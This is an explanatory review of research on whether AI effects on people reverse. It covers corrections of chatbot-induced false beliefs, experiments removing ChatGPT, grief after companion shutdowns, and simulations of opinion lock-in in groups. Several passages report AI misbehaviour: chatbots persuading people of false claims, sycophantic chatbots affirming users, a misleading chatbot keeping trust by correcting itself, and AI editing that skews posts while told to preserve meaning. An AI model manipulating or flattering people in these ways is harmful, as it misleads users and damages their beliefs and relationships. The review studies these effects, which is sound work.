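In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance. People who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than people who had received low ones. Psychologists use the term "belief perseverance" for continuing to hold a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. In a second experiment, the researchers also told participants about belief perseverance, which generally got rid of the false self-assessments.

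In 1980, Lepper, Ross and Craig Anderson gave people invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, especially if they had first written down why the connection might exist. Conversations with a chatbot may encourage people to explain their beliefs in a similar way. The chemtrails participant, for instance, went from voicing vague concern to writing that people needed to stand up to those in power.

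Related research examines the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after it has been retracted. In a standard experiment, participants read a series of statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws this. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a correction* recounts that people still tend to draw on the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this happens even when people remember the correction or when researchers have warned them that misinformation persists.

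On average, though, the leftover influence is small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD, and was only just statistically significant. It also doesn't always appear. Only one of the three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* found that damaging information about a person still influenced people's impressions after it was retracted.

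*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin, concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to combining two different effects. The correction effect is the difference in belief between people who heard only the false claim and people who also heard a correction. The persistence effect is the difference that remains between corrected people and people who never heard the claim. Chan and Albarracin had counted the first as positive and the second as negative, then averaged them.

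The blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with minus 5 for the pounds not lost gives zero, as if the diet had done nothing. The reversal fraction avoids this problem:

reversal fraction = correction effect ÷ (correction effect + persistence effect)

If the two effects are equal, their pooled average is zero, but the correction has undone half of the change.

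In a published reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never suggested corrections had no effect, and they defend pooling as a way to compare correction with persistence. They estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39 SD. Only 28% of the experiments they reviewed measured both effects, so most can't be used to calculate a reversal fraction. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may leave unsuccessful ones unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where little persisted.

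Costello and colleagues' corrections pushed belief below its starting point, but older corrections often left some influence behind. This may be partly because the studies asked different questions. Costello and colleagues asked people directly how likely the theory was to be true, whereas continued-influence studies ask people to explain events and check whether they use the retracted claim. Someone might rate the chemtrails theory as 10% likely and still think of it when a neighbour develops a cough. No one has yet asked people misled by a chatbot to explain events in this way.

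The corrections also differed. A traditional retraction can be brief. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read that a company had poisoned the water, killing fish, and then that there was no evidence against the company. This left the fish deaths unexplained. GPT-4o could answer each claim and offer another explanation, such as ordinary contrails.

Costello and colleagues tested their correction under unusually good conditions. They corrected a single conversation within minutes and told participants not to trust it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay, after repetition of the false claim, or when the claim came from a credible source. All three problems would apply to correcting a person who has discussed the same false idea with a trusted chatbot every day for months.

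### What does a correction need?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which parts of a debunking conversation matter by changing them one at a time. Their 2,193 participants already believed a conspiracy theory, rating it at about 81 out of 100 on average, so these were firmer beliefs than the ones chatbots had just created. The first experiment gave these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
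|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI did not use evidence, was clearly weaker. The AI used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Warmth and length may still help a little, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

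In a second experiment, one written message tailored to the person's belief, rather than a conversation, kept an estimated 79% of the full effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). Tailoring may matter more than the conversation format. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat, while a standard list of facts lowered it by only about 1. Little information was available yet about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how much was still unknown. A correction can therefore help before all the facts are known, though probably by less.

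People who distrusted AI responded less to debunking, but those whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group. Someone who has just learned that one chatbot misled them may therefore still listen to another.

The order of facts in a correction seems to matter less. Guidance often recommends a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, this format worked well, but no better than stating the false claim first and then the facts. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion across four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Repeating the false claim does seem to help, though. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*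 reports that the claim continued to influence readers less when the retraction explicitly reminded them of it, perhaps because they could see what needed replacing.

Even a good correction has limits. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, only 16.5% of people who began on the "true" side of the scale ended the standard conversation on the "false" side. An 11-point fall in belief would roughly cancel the average effect of one persuasive conversation, but it would undo much less of a belief built up over months.

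It is less clear who should deliver the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested this with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told 120 people health myths, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot or from a web page. Belief fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. The three sources did not differ significantly, but groups of 40 were too small to reveal a modest difference.

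Participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself, rating its trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other groups. That is a good outcome if the chatbot's error was unintentional. But a chatbot designed to mislead people could also keep their trust by correcting itself, and Costello and colleagues found that people who trust AI more are easier for it to persuade, whether its claims are true or false.

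## What happens to people's social ties when an AI is taken away?

A correction gives people something else to believe, but it can't repair a social tie. If someone has stopped asking a colleague for advice because ChatGPT answers faster, the obvious remedy is to take the AI away and see whether the person goes back to the colleague.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI deactivation with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but about 84% used it mostly for productivity and few used it mainly for company. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The experiment is therefore mainly about ties with other people. Attachment to the AI needs separate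 evidence, because losing a chatbot is itself a loss for someone who thinks of it as a friend.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319, the control group, gave them up for one day, to make the two groups' expectations and dropout rates more similar. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people were sending ChatGPT messages from another device. Of those in the 14-day group who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% had fully complied.

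Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group (P = 0.028). This small effect would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change detectably.

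When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% described improvements, 42% little or no change, and 9% mixed or worse interactions. Nearly 8% mentioned turning to other people instead of an AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations.

Participants reported all these outcomes themselves, and they knew how long they had gone without AI. Someone who has just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. But if that fully explained the results, participants would probably have reported better moods too. People who kept to the 14-day break also received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day break, and may have spent some of the extra money on evenings out.

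The attempt to keep dropout rates similar didn't work. At the end of the two weeks, 74% of the control group completed the survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues re-weighted the results to allow for this and found similar effects, but re-weighting can only adjust for differences they measured.

### After people got their AI back

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had taken the long break were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group (P = 0.016).

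The estimated benefit was 0.10 SD during the break and 0.16 SD after people got their AI back, but these figures are too imprecise to show that it grew. The P values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 SD afterwards. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the first averages four surveys during the break and the second comes from a single later survey, which 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the control group answered. Some of the benefit probably outlasted the break, but how much is uncertain.

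It is also unclear whether people had gone back to their old use of AI. The 14-day group reported spending less time on it than the control group did (0.43 SD less). But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People in the 14-day group had spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the two weeks before the study, or roughly five fewer minutes a day. They may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or they may have cut down on other assistants, which the records don't cover. The records also vary so much from person to person that a real difference could go undetected.

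If people were still using less AI, the removal was still partly in effect, and their lower loneliness might not last once their use returned to normal. If they were using as much AI as before, something else must have kept their loneliness down.

### Why adding AI is a different experiment

Most experiments on AI and social life give people a chatbot to talk to, rather than take one away, and check whether they become lonelier or see less of other people. These trials have mostly found small effects or none.

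In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than resulted from it.

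Making a chatbot friendlier doesn't seem to affect people's social ties much within a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the language model Llama every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking for some people, and colder and more formal for others. The warm versions had no detectable effect on social health, a measure combining loneliness and social connectedness (0.04 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

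A chatbot can also change how people feel about their friends without changing how often they see them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70) but spent as much time with other people. The drop in satisfaction was associated with how closely the chatbot matched friends and family in making people feel understood.

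Those people had not lost social contact, so removing the chatbot could not restore any. If it had raised their expectations of their friends, those expectations might persist after the chatbot was removed, but nobody has tested this. The trial included a group without AI, but its main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so they measure the effect of constant affirmation rather than the effect of using AI at all.

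*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did compare a chatbot with no chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness, social health and relationships didn't differ significantly between the groups. But only 155 people finished, far too few to detect an effect as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found.

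None of this contradicts the deactivation experiment. A trial that adds AI measures the effect of five or ten more minutes a day, over a few weeks, on people whose routines are already settled, while a trial that removes it measures the effect of losing a tool that people have built their routines around, possibly over several years. The conversations also differ. One prompt that Fang and colleagues assigned asked ChatGPT to help the person reflect on what they were most grateful for. Few people would otherwise have asked a colleague for that kind of help, but they might well have asked one how to fix a spreadsheet.

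Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time people usually spent on AI each day made no difference. Perhaps people gradually lose the habit of asking one another for help, a change that a trial of a few weeks would mostly miss. But early adopters may differ from later ones in ways that affect how they respond to a break.

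Adding AI has had little measurable effect on human contact, but removing it has had some. The reverse happened on X, where switching the algorithm on shifted opinions and switching it off did not. The AI result would be strange if it came from the same people, since removing AI can't restore contact that AI never displaced. The most likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues took away much more AI use than the other researchers added.

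### Did old contact return, or did the break create new habits?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human contact, partly by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. If so, two weeks without it reversed some of its influence. But nobody measured how lonely these people were before they first used ChatGPT, so the experiment gives no reversal fraction. A break from AI, like a break from Facebook, also frees up time, so it may have made people more sociable than they had ever been, even if AI had not affected their friendships.

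In the daily surveys, the gap in social contact between the groups kept widening, by about 0.02 SD a day for time spent socialising. If AI only took up time and questions that would otherwise have gone to other people, contact should have jumped as soon as the AI was gone and then levelled off. People may have needed several days to arrange to see friends, or one conversation may have led to another. Contact that builds up this way could continue after the AI returns, because a friend who has got back in touch may call again.

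The follow-up survey covered loneliness, well-being and AI use but not time spent with other people, so nobody knows whether the extra contact continued. It is also uncertain whether the contact reduced loneliness during the break. In an exploratory analysis, people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, but the researchers had randomised access to AI, not socialising. People who use AI as a tool can probably recover at least some of the contact it displaces. The evidence that a break creates lasting new habits is much weaker, because it comes from one follow-up, when people may still have been using less AI.

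The evidence covering the longest period for people who use AI as a companion is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

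How intensively people had used chatbots a year earlier had no clear association with their later well-being, once the researchers accounted for their current use and earlier well-being. This is mildly encouraging, because if past use did lasting damage, heavy users who had since cut down should still have been worse off. But the researchers measured current use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Isolation may lead people to turn to an AI companion in the first place.

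### How attachment to an AI forms

Attachment can develop within weeks, even in people who didn't go looking for a companion. Kirk and colleagues measured "separation distress" by asking participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warm versions of the chatbot scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with cold ones. Distress rose over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

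When the trial ended, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a parallel trial who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Participants who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points compared with 36), though some may have said goodbye only to be polite.

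Participants became more attached to their chatbots even as the novelty wore off. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but felt sadder when conversations ended. After a month with a warm version, participants were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on this interest a month later, so it seems to depend on repeated use.

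These participants knew from the start that they would lose access to the chatbot after a month. Users of commercial companions usually have no such date in mind, and the company can change or withdraw the companion at any time.

### What followed 30 disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases, across 19 platforms, in which a company changed or ended an AI that people used for companionship between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the company withdrew a service, model or character. In other cases, the companion remained but the company limited how much people could talk to it, restricted what they could talk about or replaced the model behind it. Companies made half of these changes at least partly for safety or legal reasons. For example, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. A measure meant to protect people from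 an AI can therefore also take away something they depend on.

For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers estimated users' distress from what they wrote on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums about the affected services, written in the 90 days before and 14 days after each disruption. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then compared the levels of these signs after each disruption with the levels predicted from the forum's earlier trend. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everyone.

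Two features of a disruption made the immediate reaction worse. One was cutting off the relationship, by removing or severely restricting something that users relied on to sustain it, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. The other was a lack of transition support, meaning practical help such as a way to save old conversations. The table shows changes in the odds that a post contained each sign of distress:

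| Sign of distress | After an average disruption | Extra if it cut off the relationship | Extra if there was no transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Stress | +6% | +12% | No clear change |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | +46% | No clear change |
| Depression | No clear change | +10% | +8% |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35% | +49% |

These are relative changes, so if 2 in 100 posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before an average disruption, about 2.2 in 100 would have shown them afterwards. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for that relative increase runs from about −1% to 25%, and the researchers estimated the effects of four features from only 19 disruptions.

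Some of the distress seems to have been short-lived. Stress fell at a rate that would erase the initial increase in about 15 days, and the extra loneliness after disruptions without support fell at a rate that would erase it in about 10. But the data end after two weeks, and a forum can also become calmer because its most upset members leave.

The results describe forums rather than individual users. If a shutdown makes distressed users post more while contented users stay quiet, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody's mental health has changed. The researchers counted all shutdowns and complete losses of access, but they included other disruptions only if users had visibly objected, so the list probably leaves out changes that people took calmly. It is still plausible that the most engaged users became more distressed in the short term, but the results don't show how many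 people suffered or for how long.

### GPT-4o, Replika and Soulmate

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests followed within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts made on X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some users wrote that they were grieving or wished they had been able to say goodbye.

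Many of these users didn't believe another model could replace the one they had lost. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". For this user, Rui was gone, even though the app and the account were still there and the new model could have answered to the same name.

Users seem to have felt anger as well as loss because they had no say in the change. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts described it that way, so the 52% figure is imprecise. The posts came from 381 accounts that had all used the hashtag, so they don't show how most GPT-4o users felt.

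OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, but users may not have regained confidence that it would stay. Users of AI companions seem to face this uncertainty regularly. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that about a sixth of discussions in one Reddit community for people with AI partners were about coping with model updates and loss.

People can mourn an AI companion that changes but remains available. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users could still talk to the same companions, but *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports signs of mourning and worse mental health. Separate studies in the same paper found that people expected to mourn an AI companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

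The companion app Soulmate shut down after about a week's notice. According to Do and colleagues, the researcher Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 users around that time. Many described the shutdown as a literal or metaphorical death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai adds that how people coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as a personality that could move between apps might try to rebuild it, while those who saw it as part of Soulmate were more likely to grieve for good.

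Rebuilding a lost companion with another AI may work better than expected. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge with their perceptions of their own companions. These people hadn't lost their companions, so the study doesn't show that a substitute would ease grief. Even if it did, the attachment would only move to another AI, which another company could withdraw.

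### Why removal doesn't restore the starting point

Taking away a companion app doesn't return people to the life they had before they downloaded it. If they became attached to the companion, they now grieve its loss, and they are left with whatever human ties they kept up while using it.

Loneliness fell when Zhao and colleagues took AI away, but rose among Reddit users after companies cut off their companions without offering support. Differences between the two groups help explain this. The people in the experiment mostly used AI as a tool, and they had agreed to give it up for two weeks at most, for $40 a week. Anyone who regarded ChatGPT as their closest friend would probably have refused. The Reddit users had not agreed to lose their companions, and many of them had no reason to think the companions would return.

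Whether people believe a loss is final also affects how they react. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyzed discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions, found that people's emotions and ways of coping depended on whom they held responsible for the change and whether they thought it could be reversed. People may spend months campaigning or waiting if they expect a companion to come back, or begin to mourn if they believe it won't.

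Grief also makes it hard to judge whether a companion's effects on other relationships are reversible. Suppose someone has been neglecting their friends for a chatbot, which then shuts down. A week later they may be lonelier than before, and a researcher surveying them then would conclude that removal had made matters worse. Three months later they might be seeing their friends again or have found another chatbot. Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes using the Reddit data.

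### Do warnings and support help?

Advance notice probably makes losing an AI easier, though most of the evidence is indirect. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people for whom it ended suddenly. The difference was greatest among those who were most attached. But losing an AI in an experiment is much less serious than losing a companion of several years, and Soulmate's users grieved despite having notice.

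In the Reddit data, poor communication before a disruption had no clear effect on the immediate reaction. But the odds of signs of depression then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to well-announced disruptions, though that estimate is uncertain. Companies gave people adequate information before only 10 of the 30 disruptions.

Advance notice also lets people say goodbye, though this doesn't suit everyone. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2% to 3.5% of people who said goodbye to most versions of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version. A goodbye may be of little comfort if the chatbot responds impersonally.

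Practical support has the stronger record in the Reddit data, but companies provided it in only 8 of the 30 disruptions. Inflection, for example, let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, ran out of funding and released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions after its online service closed. Research on that shutdown, which Do and colleagues also summarise, found that the abrupt end placed a substantial emotional and technical burden on families.

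Companies chose whether to offer support, so those that did may also have handled the rest of the change better. Some kinds of support, such as saved conversations or continued access to an old model, help people hold on to the companion, which may spare them distress without bringing them closer to other people. The designs proposed in *"Death" of a Chatbot* instead offer users an explicit ending and encourage them to build relationships with other people. Nobody has yet tested whether people who receive such an ending see more of their friends afterward.

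## Can a group stay changed after the AI has left?

Someone who has stopped using an AI may still hear its views from other people. Suppose a chatbot persuades Anna that her town should close its high street to cars, and Anna persuades her brother Ben, who has never used the chatbot. A few months later she has stopped using it and forgotten most of its arguments, but Ben keeps bringing the subject up and she keeps agreeing with him, which sustains the chatbot's effect on her.

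Mutual influence doesn't always make a change last longer. Suppose the chatbot moves Anna by 10 points, and each week she and Ben both adopt the average of their two opinions. After a week, each is 5 points from where they started, and they stay there. But people also tend to drift back towards their original views. If that drift undoes 30% of the remaining change every week, each is 3.5 points away after one week and 0.6 after six. Anna alone would have been 1.2 points away by then, which equals the pair's combined change, so together they lose the change exactly as fast as she would alone.

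Ben can keep Anna's opinion changed only if their influence on each other outweighs the fading. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which this can happen. Without contacts, a person's opinion weakens by 1% each round and halves in 69 rounds. At the model's usual settings, people with a fixed set of contacts settle on a strong shared opinion and keep it indefinitely. If they responded to one another less than a third as strongly, the opinion would fade to neutral.

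In the full model, an algorithm also recommends new contacts. When it strongly favours like-minded people, the network can split into camps with opposite opinions and no links between them. Dantas Franco and colleagues did not simulate switching the algorithm off. If everyone kept their contacts after a switch-off, as people on X mostly keep the accounts they follow, the camps could not influence each other. Introducing people at random would do more to reunite them than just ending the recommendations.

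### Groups of 50 language models

De Marzo and colleagues ran experiments in which they could add an influence to a group and then remove it. Each group had 50 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions under random names, and asked it which of two opinions to support. The agents exchanged no arguments. They had no memory of earlier steps and weren't told their own previous answer, so the group's past could affect them only through the list.

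The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun control to cats versus dogs. On "gender self-identification" versus "biological sex classification", groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to favour self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs ended with each opinion. When 90% did, nearly every run ended with biological sex classification. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups running on the same model came to favour renewables from every starting point. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B came to favour self-identification wherever they started, so whether a group can get stuck on an opinion depends on both the model and the question.

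Next, the researchers added "stubborn" agents, which always supported one opinion, and later withdrew them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents shifted the 50 ordinary agents to biological sex classification, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were withdrawn. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents were withdrawn, even though there were 225 of them. The reversal fraction after removal was therefore about 0 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

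The conformity equation that makes a group behave like a magnet predicts this difference. Stubborn agents add to the majority that everyone else sees. For a group of 50 with a fairly strong majority pull (β = 2) that starts out almost unanimous, the equation gives these results:

| Group's own leaning towards its starting opinion | Stubborn agents needed to tip it | After they leave |
|---|---|---|
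| None | 10 | Stays tipped |
| 0.1 | 15 | Stays tipped |
| 0.3 | 27 | Returns |

To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues measured the majority pull and the leaning for each model and pair of opinions, then used them to calculate where the group should tip. They moved gradually from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and back. Across the models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones, and the curves for the two directions formed a hysteresis loop.

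Part of that loop may be lag, because the researchers allowed only 50 updates at each level before measuring, or about one per agent if an update means one agent's answer. In a second test without this problem, they took 20 pairs of opinions for each model and started groups with 95% of agents opposed to the model's own leaning. The theory correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed opposed from those on which they recovered.

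By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. The last two were small models run with little or no reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which would make the problem worse.

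An agent from a tipped group gives its model's usual answer when someone questions it alone, so testing the agents one at a time would miss the change. For the same reason, the researchers could reset a group by clearing the list of opinions, which they could not do with people.

### Withdrawing 80 agents from a simulated forum

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, made their simulated people more realistic by giving 200 language-model agents the profiles of real Reddit users, including each user's stance on a topic and how much it had varied. These simulated users replied to one another's posts for 50 rounds. The researchers then repeated the discussion with 80 additional AI agents that always argued against the initial majority.

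The effect depended on the topic. The AI agents raised opposition to capitalism from 2% to 35.2%, but opposition to feminism only from 0% to 0.5%. On abortion, which most simulated users favoured, opposition rose from 7.5% to 20%. Groups of 5 or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect on that topic, and the effect first appeared with 40 agents.

The researchers tested removal in the abortion discussion by withdrawing all 80 agents after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. When the agents left after round 10, final opposition was 1 percentage point higher than without any AI. When they left after round 30, it was 5.5 points higher, and removal after round 20 gave a result in between. The 1-point and 5.5-point differences amount to 2 and 11 of the 200 simulated users, and chance could easily produce a difference of 2.

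He and colleagues conclude that beliefs become self-sustaining after a certain point, but simple fading could produce the same numbers. They measured every group at round 50, so the early-removal group had 40 rounds to recover and the late-removal group only 20. Suppose the AI agents had shifted opinion by 5.2 points by round 10 and 12.5 points by round 30, and that 44% of any shift remains after each 20 rounds without them. The early group would end up 1 point above the baseline (5.2 × 0.44 × 0.44) and the late group 5.5 points above it (12.5 × 0.44). This calculation assumes no threshold, and both shifts would eventually disappear. Measuring each group the same number of rounds after removal, and again much later, would help show which explanation is right.

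The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the shift lasted. It describes removing the agents at round 30 as equivalent to leaving them in place until the end, which would mean nearly all of the effect remained. But leaving them in place added 12.5 points in the main experiment, and 5.5 points is less than half of that.

### When an AI edits people's messages

An AI can also influence a group without taking part in its discussions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts or turn their arguments into posts. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, but the results still leaned in particular directions. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

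The researchers then modelled a network in which people read one another's edited posts. In each round, a person's new opinion combines their original opinion, with weight λ, and what they read, with weight 1 − λ. The editing keeps a share m of each opinion and pulls the rest towards the AI's own position. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

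(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.9, a bias of 1 point grows to 4.7 points, because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already shifted. With λ = 0.5, the same 1-point bias shrinks to 0.9 points. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% using the AI to edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did not simulate withdrawing the AI, but their equations imply that its effect would disappear. Without editing, opinions in the model always settle into the same state, which depends on people's original opinions and their connections. Each round, the shift in average opinion would shrink by a share λ of what remains, so with λ = 0.1 half of it would be gone in about seven rounds. The least stubborn populations, which the AI moves furthest, would take longest to recover.

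This reassuring result follows from the assumption that people's original opinions never change. If accepting an AI's version of a post also changes the author's private opinion, some of the shift could remain. LinkedIn offered an AI tool for improving posts for more than two years, but the study did not examine whether users' opinions changed after LinkedIn discontinued it.

The source of a bias can be easy to remove even when its effects on people are hard to undo. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the instructions that X gives its Grok chatbot for explaining posts to readers. Across 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to a single guideline to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

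### The lock-in hypothesis

Developers train language models partly on what people write, and people's writing increasingly reflects what they have heard from language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own observations and consults an AI that has learned from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

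λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With 100 people, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is below 1, the old evidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the old evidence gains weight faster than new observations can correct it, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. Two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. But the researchers note that people tend to give each voice less weight in larger groups, so the danger doesn't automatically grow with the number of users.

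Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in this model it lasts only while the loop keeps running. Each person in the model keeps a separate tally of their own observations, and if the AI were removed, everyone would return to that tally in the next round. Real people may not be able to separate what they have seen for themselves from what a chatbot has told them.

The people in this version also never talk to one another. But the researchers' general theorem covers any network of trust, and it implies that people can sustain the same loop without an AI. In a group of 21 who all talk to one another, this would happen if each person gave every other person's belief more than a twentieth of the weight they give their own. An AI could then start a false belief and leave, and the group would keep it going.

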